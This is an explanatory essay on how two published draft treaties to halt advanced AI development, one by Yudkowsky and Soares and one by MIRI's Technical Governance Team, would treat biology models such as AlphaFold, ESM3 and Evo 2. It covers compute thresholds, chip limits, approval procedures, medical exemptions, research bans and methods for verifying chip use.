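Two published draft treaties would write the halt into law. Under either one, a laboratory could train AlphaFold 2 without asking anyone but would need permission to train AlphaFold 3. It could train the largest biology models only if officials granted an exemption.

### Who wrote the drafts

Yudkowsky and Soares published the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They present it as an illustration, say they are not policymakers, and call its numbers guesses. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the longer MIRI agreement. (Peter Barnett is not the critic of the same surname who argues against delaying AI.) Soares commented on an earlier version of the agreement. Yudkowsky is not listed as an author or thanked by name, so its more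 favorable passages about narrow AI are weak evidence of his views.

Much of the wording is identical, including the main numbers. But the drafts differ on who gives permission and how much research they ban, and both differences matter for AlphaFold.

### The limits on training and chips

Both drafts regulate training runs by the amount of computation they use. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring. Governments must prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of any model that existed before the treaty.

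The drafts also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the limits on training. They estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a small cluster could not easily do a large training run in secret.

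According to a footnote in the draft treaty, 16 H100 chips is twice the limit that the book describes as clearly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the lower limit on the book's website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They admit that "something would be lost" if individuals could not own more than eight unmonitored H100s. But they think a limit that is too low only hampers a few people's projects, while one that is too high means "everyone dies".

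The same caution explains why the limit on training is below the size of models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1's training run was about four times the Strict Threshold, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and they do not argue that the existing models are dangerous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The low limit also leaves room for better algorithms. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so after two more years of such progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today.

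Existing models would stay in use, but Scher and colleagues add a condition for general-purpose ones. If someone has already trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought no existing AI clearly had that ability. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now might restrict them more than the authors planned. AlphaFold does no AI research, but the general-purpose models that now operate such tools for drug designers might come under the controls on use.

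### Where the biology models fall

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, then refined it for about four more days. Each chip has two cores and a top speed of 123 trillion operations a second, so 64 chips can do at most 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP over eleven days. That is below the Monitored Threshold. The true figure must be lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues treat half of top speed as realistic but optimistic.

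AlphaFold 2's cluster was about as fast as eight H100s, which is the book's limit. But the MIRI agreement also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and the cluster's 64 chips held about 2,000. DeepMind would have had to keep the cluster in a monitored facility, though it would not have needed approval for the run. A laboratory that repeated the work on eight H100s, which hold 640 gigabytes in total, would not need a monitored facility.

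DeepMind also trained the network twice, using the first version's predictions as extra examples for the second. Neither draft makes clear whether an inspector should add the two runs together. If the chips ran at top speed, the combined total would be 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and the training would need approval, but at half speed the total would stay under the approval threshold.

AlphaFold 3, introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), clearly exceeds the Monitored Threshold. Training took 256 Nvidia A100 chips about 20 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the training used at most about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even half of that would be well above the threshold. The cluster was equal to about 81 H100s, five times the limit for unmonitored hardware. A laboratory could stay within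 that limit by training the same model on 16 H100s for a few months, but it would still have to report the run.

Two other biology models took more computation to train. The largest version of ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale built to design proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, by the company's count. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion internal numbers, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per internal number for each letter gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models exceed the Strict Threshold, although neither can hold a conversation or write software.

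| System | What it works on | Training run (FLOP) | Treatment under both drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins with DNA, RNA and drugs | At most 1.4 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | Prohibited without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Prohibited without a carve-out |
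| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | Text | About 4 × 10^24 | Prohibited without a carve-out |

ESM3 is only 7% over the limit, so its developers could have complied by training it slightly less. Evo 2's developers would have had to settle for something closer to their smaller version, which has 7 billion parameters and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. That puts the smaller version in the same band as AlphaFold 3.

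The limits would affect the next generation more. By these upper bounds, AlphaFold 3 took about 18 times as much computation as AlphaFold 2. Another increase of that size would bring a successor to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well within the prohibited range. One partial way around this would be to train existing models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP, with approval required above 10^22 FLOP. The 10^23 FLOP limit is more than 13 times what AlphaFold 2 needed in total, and would be enough for AlphaFold 3 to learn a lot from newly discovered structures.

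### What approval would involve

The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to review medium-sized training runs. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, though a government could appeal against excessive delay.

Under the MIRI agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, would have to approve each run in writing. Google DeepMind, a London company, would need the consent of two foreign governments to train a protein model, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

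Developers would also have to show inspectors their code and data. This would be easy for AlphaFold, whose main training data are public, but harder for drug companies, which have valuable collections of unpublished structures. Both drafts include protections against copying. The technical body in the MIRI agreement would share details of a declared run with the United States and China, while the agency in the draft treaty would keep them to itself unless it found a violation, so a drug company might reasonably prefer the draft treaty.

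One approval would rarely be enough for a whole project. Abramson and colleagues trained a second version of AlphaFold 3 on older data only, so they could test it on structures it had not seen. That training run would have needed its own approval.

The MIRI agreement could also slow work on new designs, because above the Monitored Threshold developers could use only techniques on an official list. AlphaFold 3 replaced two main parts of AlphaFold 2, including the stage that turns the network's tables into a shape. If officials had written the list with AlphaFold 2 in mind, DeepMind would have had to wait for them to add the new parts before training AlphaFold 3 at full size.

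### The exceptions for medicine

Both drafts allow carve-outs, with medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples. A carve-out could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or provide that runs between the two thresholds are normally approved. Officials could therefore make ESM3 and Evo 2 legal without changing the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body could authorise specialised runs for medical purposes.

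Nobody would have a right to an exception, however. Under the draft treaty, two-thirds of a 15-member Executive Council would have to vote for an exception, and the agency's Director-General would have to consider the activity safe. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body could grant an exception without a vote, but the United States or China could block it.

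"Medical technology" is also vague. It plainly includes a program that finds tumours on scans. It might not include Evo 2, a research model of DNA from all kinds of living things, although officials could exempt that model as one of the "other activities" both drafts allow. The term could also include the artificial scientist that MIRI considers extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2023 exception for biology was clearer on this point because it depended on what a system learned from and whether it had started to plan, and neither draft includes those tests.

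### How far the research bans reach

Yudkowsky and Soares think limits on training would not be enough, because better algorithms could produce a more dangerous AI from the same number of operations. Both drafts restrict research too, and the draft treaty goes much further. It covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) that would make AI more capable or efficient. It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and makes no exception for narrow systems. An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work.

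The MIRI agreement restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Application-specific research, including diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, is "permitted and encouraged". An AlphaFold team would be much less likely to face restrictions under that wording. But MIRI's notes on the agreement describe a broader restriction, on research that "advances AI capabilities or performance", which better protein prediction arguably does.

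The broader ban could affect biology because narrow and general-purpose systems share methods. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 partly by hiding pieces of the aligned protein sequences and making the network fill them in, a technique they took from the language model BERT. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step, as many image generators do. Conversely, a biologist who found a more efficient way to train a diffusion model might also have found a better way to train a general-purpose model, and under the draft treaty, officials could stop her from publishing it.

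Both drafts would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose this because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. But protein models run on the same chips. AlphaFold 3's best prediction for antibodies, the basis of many modern drugs, keeps improving as researchers increase the number of random starting points from the usual five to as many as 1,000. Cheaper computation would make such large runs routine, but a freeze on chip design would keep them expensive.

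The ban on other kinds of AI responds to the risk that someone finds a method that needs far less computing power, which would make limits on chips useless. Its effect on science would depend heavily on what counts as AI. The two drafts share a definition that Scher and colleagues acknowledge is "possibly too broad" and would need changing to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Until someone narrowed it, a scientist writing a new kind of planning program for a laboratory robot might need to ask whether the work was legal.

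Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, that because nobody knows where the danger begins, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". In his talk, Scher described the research ban as "basically saying you're not allowed to do AI research". Three months later, his team wrote that it wanted restrictions narrow enough to allow "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". The later text is more careful and would be a better starting point for a government that wanted to protect AlphaFold.

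### Telling biology from general-purpose training

An exemption for biology is useful only if inspectors can tell when a developer is abusing it. This is fairly easy in one respect, because anyone who can read the code and data can see whether a model is being trained on protein structures or on internet data. Both drafts give inspectors that access for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. A dishonest developer could show inspectors a protein model and use the same hardware for something else. Scher said that research on verifying how people use chips was at an early stage. One proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips. People could still use finished models, which need little communication between groups, but large training runs would become very inefficient. This would hinder training a large protein model just as much as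 training a chatbot. Another proposal would have developers give inspectors enough information to repeat part of the computation and compare the results. That would suit AlphaFold better, because inspectors could confirm that a run was honest without blocking it.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that countries could start quickly with physical inspections. These "low-tech" methods would be more disruptive, he said, because inspectors could not distinguish as finely between acceptable and unacceptable uses. He hopes that chips will eventually be able to prove what they are doing. Scher and colleagues think secure versions of such chips could take two to five years to develop. The treaty would therefore disrupt narrow scientific AI most in its first years, when inspectors who were unsure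 about a cluster would have to order its owner to switch it off.

Officials might also refuse permission because they fear bioweapons. Bourgon warned that an AI better than any human at developing cancer cures could build them. That worry fits systems that design proteins or DNA, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, better than it fits one like AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein somebody already has.

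Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but they do not distinguish general-purpose AI from biology models. The loss of general-purpose capabilities follows directly from their aim, while much of the loss in biology is avoidable because it comes from counting operations regardless of their purpose. The drafters could reduce it by making approval automatic for models trained only on molecular data, with the 30-day deadline as a backstop and a separate check for biological weapons. Inspectors would already have the code and data needed to apply this rule.
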